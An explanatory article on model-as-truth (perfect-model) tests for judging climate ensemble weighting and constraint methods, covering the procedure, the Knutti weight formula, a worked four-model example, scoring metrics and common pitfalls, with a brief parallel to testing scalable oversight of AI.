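# Model-as-truth tests: checking ensemble and oversight methods when the right answer is unavailable

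## The problem: judging a method before the answer is known

A model-as-truth test is a way to check a forecasting method when nobody will know the right answer for decades. Climate scientists use it on methods that combine many simulations of the future climate into one estimate with a range around it. They treat one simulation as the real world, give the method only that simulation's past, and compare the method's forecast with the simulation's future. Researchers who study how people can supervise artificial intelligence (AI) run similar experiments.

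### Models, ensembles and projections

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the climate, usually on a grid covering the globe. Scientists give it the outside influences on the climate, called forcings, which include greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and aerosols (fine particles that on balance cool the planet). The program solves the equations of motion for air and water, and uses approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as convection. In *ClimateBench v2.0*, a proposed set of standard tests for climate models, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) point out that modellers have fitted many of these formulas to limited observations, so even a "physical" model is not based purely on physics.

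The program produces a projection for the coming decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, distinguishes projections from predictions. According to the IPCC wording in *climate projection*, an entry in the online scientific vocabulary Loterre, a projection is the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology that may never come true. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) describes the newest scenarios, which range from high levels of climate change, through a middle course based on current policy, to low levels in line with international agreements.

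An ensemble is a set of model simulations of the same thing, used together to give an estimate and a range. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects simulations from the world's climate models in numbered rounds. Most of the studies below use CMIP5 or CMIP6. The seventh round is under way. *All things CMIP7* (2026), a November seminar held by the climate-modelling project EERIE, covered results from data that groups had just submitted or were about to submit.

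*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that a CMIP ensemble contains whatever the institutions with the money and interest chose to contribute. Nobody designs it as a statistical sample. Users still hope that agreement among the models means a result is robust and, more ambitiously, that the spread of the models approximates the probability of each outcome.

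### Why nobody can score a projection for 2050

A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, and collects thousands of such results under conditions much like those of the next forecast. A climate projection for 2050 can be checked only once, after the decisions that depended on it have been made. Scientists have scored old projections, but only decades later. By then, Watson-Parris and colleagues note, newer models had long since replaced the ones that made the projections.

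Waiting for the measurements would not settle everything. If actual emissions follow none of the scenarios, no projection can be compared cleanly with what happened. The climate also varies on its own, through El Niño and slower swings in the ocean, and a flawless model would reproduce the statistics of those swings but not their timing. Because there is only one Earth to compare with, a gap between model and measurement may reflect a bad model or an unusual decade.

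### The case against one model, one vote

The traditional way to combine an ensemble is to count every model equally, which climate scientists call "model democracy". One objection is that research groups share literature, data sets and sections of code, so some models with different names are near-copies. In a 2018 study that Abramowitz and colleagues review, Boé counted how many whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land, sea ice) pairs of models shared, and found that even one identical component made their results measurably closer. Agreement among three variants of one model is therefore rather weak evidence, but an equal count treats them as three separate models.

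Models also differ in quality. When Watson-Parris and colleagues ran basic physical checks on 60 CMIP6 models, some failed, for example by not balancing the planet's energy budget in a simulation with no change in forcing. Such differences are hard to turn into a ranking because the order of the models changes with the variable. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that historical data have not allowed anyone to identify a best model. So there are good objections to equal weights, but they are not enough to determine which unequal weights to use.

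Weighting methods count some ensemble members more than others, usually according to how well they fit past observations and how distinct they are from other members. Knutti, Sanderson and colleagues (2017) proposed a widely used scheme based on both criteria. Weighting is one kind of constraint method, meaning any procedure that uses past observations to shift or narrow an ensemble's projection. Weighting is meant to give a better central estimate, or a narrower range that planners can still trust. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2023), in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant*, applied the Knutti scheme to summer temperatures in China. Their central estimate for mid-century stayed at about 2.3 °C of warming relative to 1995–2014, but the range shrank by 18%, mostly at the hot end.

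Official climate projections already use these methods. *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's latest full assessment, was the first in any IPCC report to combine scenario projections with observational constraints to produce its range for global temperature. The same assessment states that no universal, robust weighting method exists. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes that passage to argue against merging models into one forecast at all.

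The methods also shift projections in different directions. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by the statistical likelihood of the observations under each, and gets higher projections than the unweighted CMIP6 ensemble. But constraints based on recent warming trends tend to lower the top of the range, because the CMIP6 models that warmed most in recent decades match the observations worst. A planner who has both results needs some way to choose between the methods.

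### Why a good fit to the past proves little

The natural way to choose a method is to check which one best reproduces the recorded climate. Li and colleagues separate two assumptions behind this. It is reasonable to have less confidence in a model that simulates the past badly, but it does not follow that a model that simulates the past well will be more reliable about the future.

One reason is that modelling groups develop their models against the same observations. Two models can simulate today's climate similarly and still have very different climate sensitivities (the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide). Errors can also cancel. A model with high sensitivity and strong cooling from aerosols can produce the same twentieth-century temperatures as a model with low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling, but their projections diverge once aerosol pollution falls and greenhouse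 gases keep rising.

Watson-Parris and colleagues quantified this ambiguity. They used the global temperature record simulated by one full climate model, the Norwegian NorESM2-LM, to estimate sensitivity and aerosol strength in a much simpler model. Many combinations fitted the record up to 2014, and the warming they implied for 2050 varied by almost a degree. Adding 2015–2025 roughly halved the variance of that estimate. The set-up was idealised, with one model as the truth and only global averages, but it shows that a long record can leave future warming uncertain.

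*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) cites a 2010 demonstration by Weigel and colleagues that weights which misjudge the models' real skill can give less reliable projections than equal weights. Herger and colleagues found in 2018 that picking models for performance alone, ignoring near-copies, can produce a worse average than picking them at random. A new method therefore has to do better than equal weighting.

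### Splitting the historical record

One useful check is to hold back some data, fitting the weights on one part of the record and testing them on the rest. This catches overfitting, where a method fits accidental features of its data. *A framework for testing the ability of models to project climate change* also discusses a stricter version, the differential split-sample test, in which the two parts differ in climate. For example, a method fitted on cool years might be tested on warm ones.

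The short record makes splitting difficult. Abramowitz and colleagues estimate that 60 or fewer years of high-quality data are available for most regional and global uses. Each half of such a record may cover only part of a slow natural fluctuation.

Past warming is also too small to test how a method handles the warming projected for the future. According to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 level by 2025 and was growing at 0.27 °C per decade. Even if that rate stays the same, warming would reach about 2 °C in 2050, well above anything in either half of the record, and projections for 2100 under high emissions are much higher.

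In *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018) give an example of what a check against past data can miss. Statistical downscaling uses a relationship learned from the past to turn coarse model output into local detail. The researchers treated a fine-grained simulation as the observations and a blurred copy of it as the climate model, then tried two versions of one common technique on daily maximum temperatures in the United States. The versions performed almost identically over 1979–2008, but one was clearly worse over the late 2080s and early 2090s, especially in summer. At a point in southern Florida, most of the future values were higher than any in the training data, so this version fell back on a crude rule for extremes and gave temperatures that were far too high.

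Two other sources of evidence help somewhat. Reconstructions of ancient climates cover much larger changes, although Abramowitz and colleagues found that few researchers had used them to test weights. The historical simulations of CMIP6 end in 2014, so the years since then are new to that generation of models. Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve all observations after 2015 for testing, a period with nearly a third of the total warming to date. They caution that this period can expose a model that is inconsistent with the observed warming but cannot reliably rank the rest, because a single decade contains so much natural variability.

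### The test and its names

The model-as-truth test replaces the unknown future with a simulated one. The scientist takes a model out of the ensemble and treats its output as if it described the real Earth. The method receives only the historical part of that output, known as pseudo-observations, and uses it to weight or constrain the remaining models, exactly as it would use real measurements. It then produces a projection for, say, 2050. Because the removed model's output for 2050 already exists, the scientist can immediately score the projection alongside one that weights the remaining models equally. The scientist then repeats the test with another model as the truth. The simulated future includes the strong forcing that the historical record lacks, but the model that produced it may share errors with the others.

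Model-as-truth tests are also called "perfect-model tests" or "pseudo-reality tests". Lanzante and colleagues warn that "perfect model" can mislead newcomers, since the model is correct only by definition, for the length of the experiment, and nobody is suggesting that it is infallible. "Leave-one-model-out" describes using each ensemble member in turn as the stand-in for the truth. Li and colleagues use "imperfect model test" as another synonym, but the phrase is more useful for a harder version, in which the stand-in comes from outside the ensemble the method uses, for example from a newer generation of models.

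"Perfect model" also has an unrelated meaning that often causes confusion. In studies of predictability, scientists start one model many times from almost identical conditions and see how long the runs stay close together. *Demo of Perfect Model Predictability Functions*, a guide to the climpred software package for such work, describes comparing the runs with one another or with their average, without using observations. For *CESM2 Perfect Model Prediction Ensembles, 2030*, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran its model 15 times from each of five starting states, with only tiny differences in air temperature between the 15 runs. Such studies measure how far ahead anyone could forecast if the model were exactly right, and they don't test any method of combining models. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) uses the term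 in a third way, where the task is to recover a model's known settings from its output.

### Early uses in climate science

The idea is at least 25 years old. Räisänen and Palmer (2001), in *A probability and decision-model analysis of a multi-model ensemble*, treated 17 simulations from the second CMIP round as a probability forecast and assessed it by what they called cross-verification. They described the result as an upper estimate of the forecast's quality, so they did not assume it would do as well in the real world.

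In *Probabilistic forecasts of near-term climate change based on a resampling ensemble technique*, Räisänen and Ruokolainen (2006) used each of 21 models in turn as "pseudo-truth" for a forecast built from the other 20. They weighted all models equally and tested whether they could enlarge a small ensemble by reusing other periods with the same amount of global warming, which turned 21 simulated changes into 420. This improved their error score for temperature by about 4% in 2011–2020 and by little more than 1% for the 2070s. Because the test could not reveal a bias common to the whole sample, they also compared their forecasts with the warming observed up to the 1990s. Observed warming fell outside the central 90% range over about 8% of the land area, close to the expected 10%.

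Downscaling researchers used variants of the design from 2006 onwards. Between 2015 and 2018, a series of studies listed by Abramowitz and colleagues extended it to weighting and subset selection. In 2024, O’Reilly, Brunner and colleagues applied the same test to five constraint methods in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*. Watson-Parris and colleagues now propose it for machine-learned climate models, which would have to predict the future of several physical models from those models' historical output alone.

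Results have differed between studies. In Herger and colleagues' 2018 tests, choosing models by their average temperatures over 1956–2013 improved projections for the rest of the century, while choosing them by temperature trend did not. For summers in China, Li and colleagues found that regional trends helped and average temperatures did not. Scale may explain part of the difference, because trends at single grid boxes did not help in Li and colleagues' tests either. It seems unwise to apply a result from one variable or region to another without running the test again.

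### The same difficulty in supervising AI

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to approve work they cannot check, such as a long proof or a large change to software. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. In one such method, a second system criticises the first one's answer before a person decides. But a supervisor who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one also cannot tell whether the criticism improved the decision. Experimenters therefore test these methods on questions whose answers they know and the supervisor does not. In sandwiching, for example, non-experts supervise a model more able than they are, and the experimenter scores the outcome against experts or known answers.

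## Running the test step by step

A model-as-truth test consists of one short procedure, repeated for every model in the ensemble:

1. Remove one model and treat it as the truth.
2. Give the method the truth's output for the historical period, and nothing later.
3. Fit the method by comparing the remaining models with that historical output.
4. Use the fitted method to predict the truth's future from the remaining models' futures.
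5. Score the prediction against the future that the truth simulated. Score a baseline in the same way, usually the plain average of the same remaining models.
6. Put the model back, remove the next one, and repeat until every model has played the truth.
7. Average the scores over all the rotations.

Abramowitz and colleagues describe the same sequence for methods that weight models and methods that select a subset. For subset selection, they suggest a random subset of the same size as a second baseline, to show whether the selection did better than chance.

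Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, ran the procedure on 33 CMIP6 models. For each model treated as the truth, they gave the method that model's output for 1980–2014 and had it predict the model's global warming, relative to 1995–2014, for the middle and end of the century under a low-emission and a high-emission scenario. They then repeated steps 3 and 4 with real data. Under high emissions, the weighted projection for 2081–2100 was 3.7 °C of warming, compared with 4.1 °C with equal weights.

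The "equal weights" baseline in step 5 can give equal weight to runs, models or institutes. In *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) compared three averages with real observations: all 81 runs in their collection, the 38 models, and one run per institute. The average of all 81 runs usually had the smallest error and the one-per-institute average the largest, perhaps because the archive holds more copies of the better models. The choice of baseline therefore affects how good a method looks. For their model-as-truth test, they kept one run from each of 21 institutes. With one run treated as the truth, the mean of the other 20 was the baseline.

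### The weight formula

Step 3 depends on the method. In the scheme of Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, model i receives the weight

w_i ∝ exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the scientist computes the right-hand side for every model, then divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to one. The projection is the weighted average of the models' futures.

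The numerator is larger for models that fit the past better. D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, or the pseudo-observations in a test. Knutti and colleagues use the root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At a distance of σ_D the numerator is 0.37, at twice that distance 0.018, and at three times 0.0001. A large σ_D makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one gives a few models almost all the weight, but the order of the numerators stays the same.

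The denominator corrects for near-copies. S_ij is the distance between models i and j, computed like D_i but without using observations. If model i resembles no other model, every term in the sum is close to zero and the denominator is about 1. If it has one identical copy, S_ij is zero for that pair, the corresponding term is 1 and the denominator becomes 2, so each of the two models gets half the weight it would have had alone. The constant σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. Brunner and colleagues point out that extreme values of σ_S cancel the correction, because all the denominators become equal when every model counts as unique (very small σ_S) or as a copy of all the others (very large σ_S). They estimated σ_S from models that had contributed several runs, since runs of the same model are certainly copies and differ only through natural variability.

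The tester still has to choose what the distances measure. For Arctic sea ice, Knutti and colleagues combined four quantities: the average September ice extent, its trend, the map of average temperature for each month, and the year-to-year variability of those temperatures. They divided each distance by its median across the models before adding them up, so that no quantity dominated because of its units. The case for weighting is unusually strong here because some models simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now. For global temperature, Brunner and colleagues used maps of temperature and air pressure, their variability, and the temperature trend. They removed the global average from the maps because being too warm or too cold overall does not make a model project more or less warming.

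The denominator could wrongly penalise two independently built models as copies when they resemble each other only because both are close to reality. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that, for the quantities they used, models are typically much farther from the observations than duplicates are from each other, and that their results hardly depend on how strongly they penalise similarity. That seems a fair answer for present models, though it would weaken if models improved a great deal.

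### A worked example with four models

Suppose an ensemble has four models, A to D, that warmed by 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 °C over the historical period and will warm by a further 2.0, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.8 °C. The method compares only past warming, so D_i is the difference in past warming. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the denominator and set σ_D to 0.2 °C.

With model B as the truth, the method receives 0.8 °C as the "observed" past warming. Models A and C each miss this by 0.2 °C, so both get exp(−1) = 0.368. Model D misses it by 0.4 °C and gets exp(−4) = 0.018. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.754, gives weights of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The weighted prediction is 0.488 × 2.0 + 0.488 × 3.0 + 0.024 × 3.8 = 2.53 °C. Equal weights give (2.0 + 3.0 + 3.8)/3 = 2.93 °C. Model B's true future is 2.6 °C, so the weighted prediction is 0.07 °C too low and the unweighted one 0.33 °C too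 high.

The other three rotations work in the same way (all temperatures in °C):

| Truth | Past warming | True future | Weights on the others | Weighted prediction | Error | Equal-weight prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.0 | B 0.95, C 0.05, D 0.00 | 2.62 | +0.62 | 3.13 | +1.13 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.6 | A 0.49, C 0.49, D 0.02 | 2.53 | −0.07 | 2.93 | +0.33 |
| C | 1.0 | 3.0 | A 0.02, B 0.49, D 0.49 | 3.17 | +0.17 | 2.80 | −0.20 |
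| D | 1.2 | 3.8 | A 0.00, B 0.05, C 0.95 | 2.98 | −0.82 | 2.53 | −1.27 |

The squared errors average 0.27 with weighting and 0.76 without. Their square roots, the root-mean-square errors, are 0.52 °C and 0.87 °C, so weighting reduces the error by 40%.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the cases where A or D, the models at the two ends, is the truth. Weighting barely helps when C is the truth. Brunner and colleagues similarly found, in a version of their test that used older models as the truth, that the largest improvements often came when the truth was far from the ensemble's average.

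The two end models also produce the largest remaining errors, because a weighted average can never lie outside the range of the models it averages. When D is the truth, the hottest future left in the ensemble is 3.0 °C, so no set of weights can get closer than 0.8 °C. Over the four rotations, the lowest error any weighting could reach is 0.50 °C, and the formula's error is 0.52 °C. A straight line fitted through the past and future warming of the three remaining models can extrapolate beyond their range, and its error over the same rotations is only 0.17 °C. That error is small partly because the invented numbers lie close to a line, but the example shows how one test can compare quite different constraint methods.

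Research on the real ensemble has used much the same design. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* weighted CMIP6 simulations by how realistic and distinct their 1970–2014 warming trends were. In a leave-one-model-out test, the method did well on probabilistic measures and on the correlation between predicted and actual warming.

### Fitting the ensemble as a whole

Knutti and colleagues score each model separately in their numerator. The main alternative is to fit all the weights together so that the models' weighted average comes as close as possible to the observations. In *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) call these "individual" and "ensemble" performance weighting, and express both in terms of probability.

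In individual weighting, the weight of model i is proportional to P(Y | M_i) × P(M_i), where P(Y | M_i) is the probability of the observations Y if model i were right apart from random errors, and P(M_i) is the model's plausibility before seeing the data. If the errors follow a bell curve and all models start out equally plausible, this product gives the numerator of the formula above.

In ensemble weighting, the unknown is the whole set of weights, w. Each set defines an average model, M* = Σ w_i M_i, and has a probability proportional to P(Y | M*) × P(w). The result is a probability distribution over sets of weights, which is useful because several sets can fit equally well. In the four-model example with B as the truth, a mixture of half A and half C reproduces the past warming of 0.8 °C exactly and predicts 2.5 °C. A mixture of two-thirds A and one-third D also reproduces the past warming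 exactly, but predicts 2.6 °C.

Ensemble weighting handles copies of a model without a separate correction. Grusdt and colleagues built two artificial models of surface temperature, one perfect in the eastern hemisphere and the other in the western, with equally large errors elsewhere, so the best mixture is half of each. They then added up to ten copies of the second model. The first model's share fell to one in eleven under individual weighting but stayed at a half under ensemble weighting, because an extra copy adds nothing new to the mixture. The same happened with a pair of real CMIP6 models. They conclude that separate independence weights are unnecessary. However, they ran individual weighting without a correction for similarity, which the denominator in Knutti and colleagues' formula is meant to provide.

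Unlike individual weighting, a joint fit can give a mediocre model a large weight if its errors offset those of another model. Herger and colleagues exploit this with a simpler whole-ensemble fit, in which each run is either included or excluded. They look for the subset whose average has the smallest error, and they use an optimisation program because 81 runs have about 2 × 10²³ possible subsets of 40. For temperature, the best subsets contained only six to ten runs. Someone who wants a good average has reason to prefer such a fit, but individual weighting is a more direct way to rank the models.

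Ensemble weighting relies on averaging, which narrows the projected range even before any data are used. How much it narrows depends on P(w), the starting distribution over sets of weights. If P(w) treats every set as equally likely, most sets of weights for 38 models are fairly even mixtures, and their averages have only about 16% of the standard deviation of the models themselves. Grusdt and colleagues recommend a starting distribution that favours uneven mixtures, which retains about 71%. Even so, when they projected warming with 38 CMIP6 models, the unweighted 90% range was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range from the starting weights alone. They therefore want researchers to publish the projection from the starting weights next to the final one, to show how much of the narrowing comes from the data.

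### Mistakes that spoil a run

The procedure is easy to program and also easy to get wrong. Most mistakes make the method look better than it is.

**Future data in the fit.** The truth's future can enter the method through design choices. Someone might choose past warming as the quantity to compare because it tracks future warming across all four models in the example. That choice has already used the future of whichever model later plays the truth. A strict test would repeat the choice within each rotation, using only the remaining models, or settle it beforehand on physical grounds. The same applies to any adjustable constant, such as σ_D. Brunner and colleagues compared five mixtures of trend and non-trend measures on CMIP6 truths and picked the best. They then ran a second test with pseudo-observations from CMIP5 models, which had not been used to set σ_D. The median improvement was smaller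 this time, which they did not find surprising given how much the two generations differ.

Many groups submit several runs of one model that differ only in their starting conditions. One model in Brunner and colleagues' collection had 50 runs. If the scientist removes one run but leaves the other runs of that model in the ensemble, the method easily picks them out, because they match the pseudo-observations far better than any model matches the real Earth.

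In the four-model example, suppose model D has an identical twin that stays in the ensemble when D serves as the truth. The twin has a distance of zero and receives 72% of the weight. The prediction rises from 2.98 to 3.57 °C, and the error shrinks from 0.82 to 0.23 °C, although the method is unchanged. The equal-weight baseline's error falls less, from 1.27 to 0.95 °C.

Brunner and colleagues remove all runs of the truth model together. Closely related models with different names can cause the same problem, so Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, also exclude any model that is closer to the truth model than the best model in the archive is to the real observations.

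**Pseudo-observations should go through the same preparation as the real measurements.** Before comparing models and measurements, scientists put them on a common grid, average them over a period and blank out regions without data. If the method is given complete global coverage in the test but a record with gaps in actual use, the test is too easy. Herger and colleagues calibrated their subsets on a data set that covers only land, and in the test they blanked out the same missing areas in every model, for both the past and the future.

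Such matching is rarely perfect. Sanderson and colleagues averaged each model over all the years from 1976 to 2005, but averaged each observational data set over only the years it covered in that period. Pseudo-observations also contain no measurement error. Herger and colleagues obtained quite different subsets when they calibrated on different temperature data sets, which also varied in coverage, and a test with error-free pseudo-observations would not reveal this sensitivity. Averaging several runs of the truth model into one set of pseudo-observations creates another mismatch. The real record is a single run, with all its natural variability, so the averaged pseudo-observations are smoother than real observations.

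Some methods remove the ensemble's present-day bias as part of the fit. If the baseline keeps that bias, the method can score better simply because models that are too warm today tend to stay too warm. Sanderson and colleagues criticize a 2013 test by Bishop and Abramowitz on these grounds, arguing that it did not establish that the method would predict future changes any better than a plain average.

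Herger and colleagues' results suggest the concern is justified. Choosing subsets by average historical temperature improved their predictions of absolute temperatures, but the gain almost disappeared when they used the same subsets to predict how much the truth would warm between 2006–2035 and 2071–2100.

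## Scoring the best estimate and the stated range

A constraint method produces a best estimate and a range around it, and it can improve one while making the other worse. Testers therefore use several scores, most of them borrowed from weather forecasting. Each score misses some errors, and some scores give odd results when the truth comes from the ensemble itself.

### Errors of the best estimate

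The usual score for the best estimate is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)² ]

Here N is the number of models that take a turn as the truth, f_i is the best estimate when model i is the truth, and o_i is the future that model i simulated. Squaring makes large errors dominate. In the four-model example, where the RMSE of the weighted predictions was 0.52 °C, the two end models account for 97% of the sum of squared errors. The RMSE also ignores the stated range, so a method that projects 2.5 ± 0.1 °C gets the same score as one that projects 2.5 ± 2 °C.

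Correlation measures whether the method predicts more warming for the truths that warm more. In the example, the correlation between the weighted predictions and the true futures is 0.66. Adding 1 °C to every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged but raise the RMSE from 0.52 to 1.11 °C. Correlation also doesn't test the stated range. O'Reilly and colleagues used it only to diagnose where a method's skill came from. Their methods' projections correlated positively with the true changes in European summer temperature, but the correlations for precipitation were lower and often negative.

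In a leave-one-model-out test, correlation is useless for comparing a method with the plain average. Removing a model that warms a lot lowers the average of the others, so the plain average is lowest when the hottest model is treated as the truth. Its correlation with the truth is exactly −1 for any ensemble, and almost any method would beat that.

### Checking the range

Coverage is the share of truths that fall inside the stated range. An 80% range should contain the truth in about 80% of cases. If it contains fewer, the method is overconfident, and if it contains many more, the range is wider than necessary. Coverage does not measure how far outside the range a truth fell. It is also coarse when there are few truths. With 21 models as truths, 17 hits give 81% coverage and 15 give 71%, so missing two more models can turn a good result into a worrying one.

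The spread/error ratio compares the typical width of the projections with the typical size of their errors:

Spread/error = √[ (1/N) Σ s_i² ] / RMSE

where s_i is the standard deviation of the projection when model i is the truth. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence and a ratio above 1 the opposite. Because the formula pools all the cases, projections that are too wide can hide others that are much too narrow. The weighted projections in the four-model example have a ratio of 0.79, which looks like mild overconfidence. Yet when model A is the truth, nearly all the weight goes to model B, and the standard deviation is only 0.09 °C while the error is 0.62 °C. When D is the truth, the figures are 0.09 and 0.82 °C. The wide projections for B and C, which happen to have small errors, make up the difference.

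A rank histogram gives more detail. For each truth, the tester sorts the ensemble's values from lowest to highest and adds one to the tally for the position where the truth falls among them. If the ensemble is reliable, every position should come up about equally often. A U shape usually indicates that the ensemble is too narrow, because the truth falls at the ends too often. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* cautions that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram, and that a U shape can come from a bias that changes with circumstances. For example, an ensemble that is too warm in one region and too cold in another will give a U shape when the tester pools the two regions, even if its width is right.

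In a leave-one-model-out test, these scores are almost meaningless for the unweighted ensemble. With one run per model, each model fills a different rank, so the histogram is always flat. The full range of the remaining models always contains the truth except when the hottest or coldest model plays that role, which means 19 times out of 21 in a 21-model ensemble. The spread/error ratio is always √[(N−1)/N], which is 0.87 for four models and 0.98 for 21, whatever the models simulate. The range scores can still be used to check whether a weighting method has made the range too narrow, but not whether the original ensemble was wide enough.

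O'Reilly and colleagues likewise note that substantial overconfidence cannot really arise in such a test. They instead took their truths from a newer generation of models than the ensembles they were testing. In this harder test, the five methods' projections of summer temperature were generally overconfident before and after the constraint.

### One score for the whole projection

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the estimate and the range together. For one truth o it is

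CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

where F(x) is the probability that the projection gives to values up to x, and H(x) is 0 below the truth and 1 from the truth upwards. The tester averages it over all the truths. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity itself. If the projection is a single number, the CRPS is simply the size of the error.

Take model B as the truth again, with a future warming of 2.6 °C. The equal-weight projection gives a probability of one third each to 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 °C. F is therefore 1/3 between 2.0 and 3.0 °C and 2/3 between 3.0 and 3.8 °C, and the score is

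(1/3)² × 0.6 + (2/3)² × 0.4 + (1/3)² × 0.8 = 0.333 °C

The same calculation with the weighted projection gives 0.248 °C. The skill-score form turns the comparison into a relative gain:

CRPSS = 1 − CRPS of the method / CRPS of the baseline

The skill score in this case is 1 − 0.248/0.333, or 0.26. A perfect projection would score 1, a method that only matched the baseline would score 0, and a worse method would score below 0. The error of the best estimate fell much more, from 0.33 to 0.07 °C. The CRPS improved less because the weighted projection puts nearly all its probability on 2.0 and 3.0 °C, both of which are wrong. Over all four rotations, the CRPS falls from 0.644 to 0.486 °C, a skill score of 0.25.

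The CRPS is probably the best choice for anyone who wants a single number, but it does not show whether a gain came from a better central estimate or a better spread. O'Reilly and colleagues tested five methods, labelled A to E, on three European regions. For summer temperature, the gains of D and E came almost entirely from better central estimates, while B's gains in northern and central Europe also came partly from a better spread. Combining all five methods gave the lowest RMSE in the Mediterranean, but B performed badly there and made the combined range far too wide.

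The best method may therefore depend on the user. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that users who mainly want accurate projections of central European summers might choose method B or D. Those worried about unlikely outcomes might prefer the combination, because the truth fell outside its 1–99% range about as often as it should.

Average scores can also hide failures. When Brunner and colleagues used older models as the truth, weighting improved the median CRPS by 12 to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but made the projection worse for about 15% of the truths, by up to about 25%. The worst case was a Japanese model, MIROC-ESM. Its simulated past led the method to lower the projection, but the model then warmed more than the unweighted average. For some other truths, weighting improved the projection under one emission scenario but worsened it under the other. There is only one real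 Earth, so a planner needs to know how often and how badly a method fails, as well as its average gain.

### Choosing the baseline

A skill score depends on the baseline as well as the method. The five methods that O'Reilly and colleagues tested did not all start from the same simulations, and methods with a better starting ensemble tended to end with a better CRPS. To account for this, they also calculated the CRPSS. But the relative gains it measures were larger where the unconstrained projection was less accurate, so a method could achieve a high CRPSS partly by starting from a poor ensemble.

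The simplest baseline is the average of all available runs. Herger and colleagues call this bad practice because it gives the most weight to the models with the most runs. Averaging each model's runs before averaging across models fixes this, but still counts near-copies with different names separately. Using one run per institute removes many of these near-copies, and Abramowitz and colleagues recommend it as the best general-purpose choice. They caution that different institutes sometimes submit nearly the same model, in which case only one should be kept, and that one institute may have built two truly different models that should both be kept.

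The most principled baseline is not always the hardest to beat. Herger and colleagues' 81-run average had a smaller error than the more principled one-per-institute average. Their best subsets still reduced the 81-run average's error by 10 to 20% for temperature and about 12% for precipitation. Beating only the one-per-institute average would have been weaker evidence for a method. Testers could easily report comparisons with both averages.

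For methods that select a subset of runs, the full average is a harder baseline than a random subset of the same size. Averaging more runs cancels more of their individual errors, so the average of six runs chosen at random will usually be less accurate than the average of 20. A selection rule can therefore do better than a random subset but worse than the full average.

Herger and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of every size for their comparison with observations. A subset of the individually best runs can do worse than these random subsets. As the subset of best runs grew from one run to four, the error of its average rose, because several of the top-ranked runs came from the same model, MPI-ESM, and shared its errors.

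### Three ways of selecting models, tested on the future

The gains of 10 to 20% show only that the selected runs fit the period used to select them. To see whether the gains would last, Herger and colleagues ran the model-as-truth test on their 21 runs, one from each institute. They treated each run in turn as the truth and searched the other 20 for the subset whose average best matched it over 1956–2013.

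They did this for three quantities at every grid cell: the average temperature, the sequence of ten-year running averages, and the linear trend over the 58 years. They then tested the same subsets against the truth's future under high emissions. They used 2071–2100 for the two kinds of average and the longer period 2006–2100 for trends, because natural variability can strongly affect a 30-year trend in a single grid cell. The baseline was the average of all 20 runs.

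| Quantity used to select the subset | Gain in RMSE for the same quantity in the future | Coverage of the 10–90% range (target: 80%) | Gain for the change in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | Almost as large as in 1956–2013 | Slightly above target | Almost none |
| Ten-year running averages | Almost as large as in 1956–2013 | Slightly above target | Almost none |
| Linear trend | Soon disappears | Below target for small subsets | Almost none |

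The last column refers to the change between 2006–2035 and 2071–2100. Results for a moderate-emission scenario were very similar.

To measure coverage, Herger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each subset, took its 10th and 90th percentiles, and counted how often the truth fell between them across all grid cells and all truths. Subsets chosen on either kind of average had ranges that were slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. Using small subsets chosen on trends would have been worse than doing nothing, because their estimates were no better than the plain average and their ranges were too narrow. A tester should therefore check coverage before choosing a subset size, since the size with the smallest error in the past may give too narrow a range.

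Selecting models by average temperature did well in the first test because models that are too warm today tend to stay too warm. If the model treated as truth is warm, a subset that matches its present temperature will also match much of its future temperature. But subtracting the present from the future cancels a constant bias, so having matched that bias doesn't help predict the change in temperature.

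Herger and colleagues link the persistent bias to climate sensitivity. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because subsets with the right sensitivity should also have predicted the change in temperature better, but their predictions were hardly better.

The gain for absolute temperature is still useful for some purposes. Researchers often feed climate projections into models of crops, rivers and other systems that respond to actual temperatures, and a smaller initial bias reduces the need for complicated corrections. Sea ice also depends on absolute temperature. But the gain is little help in estimating how much a region will warm.

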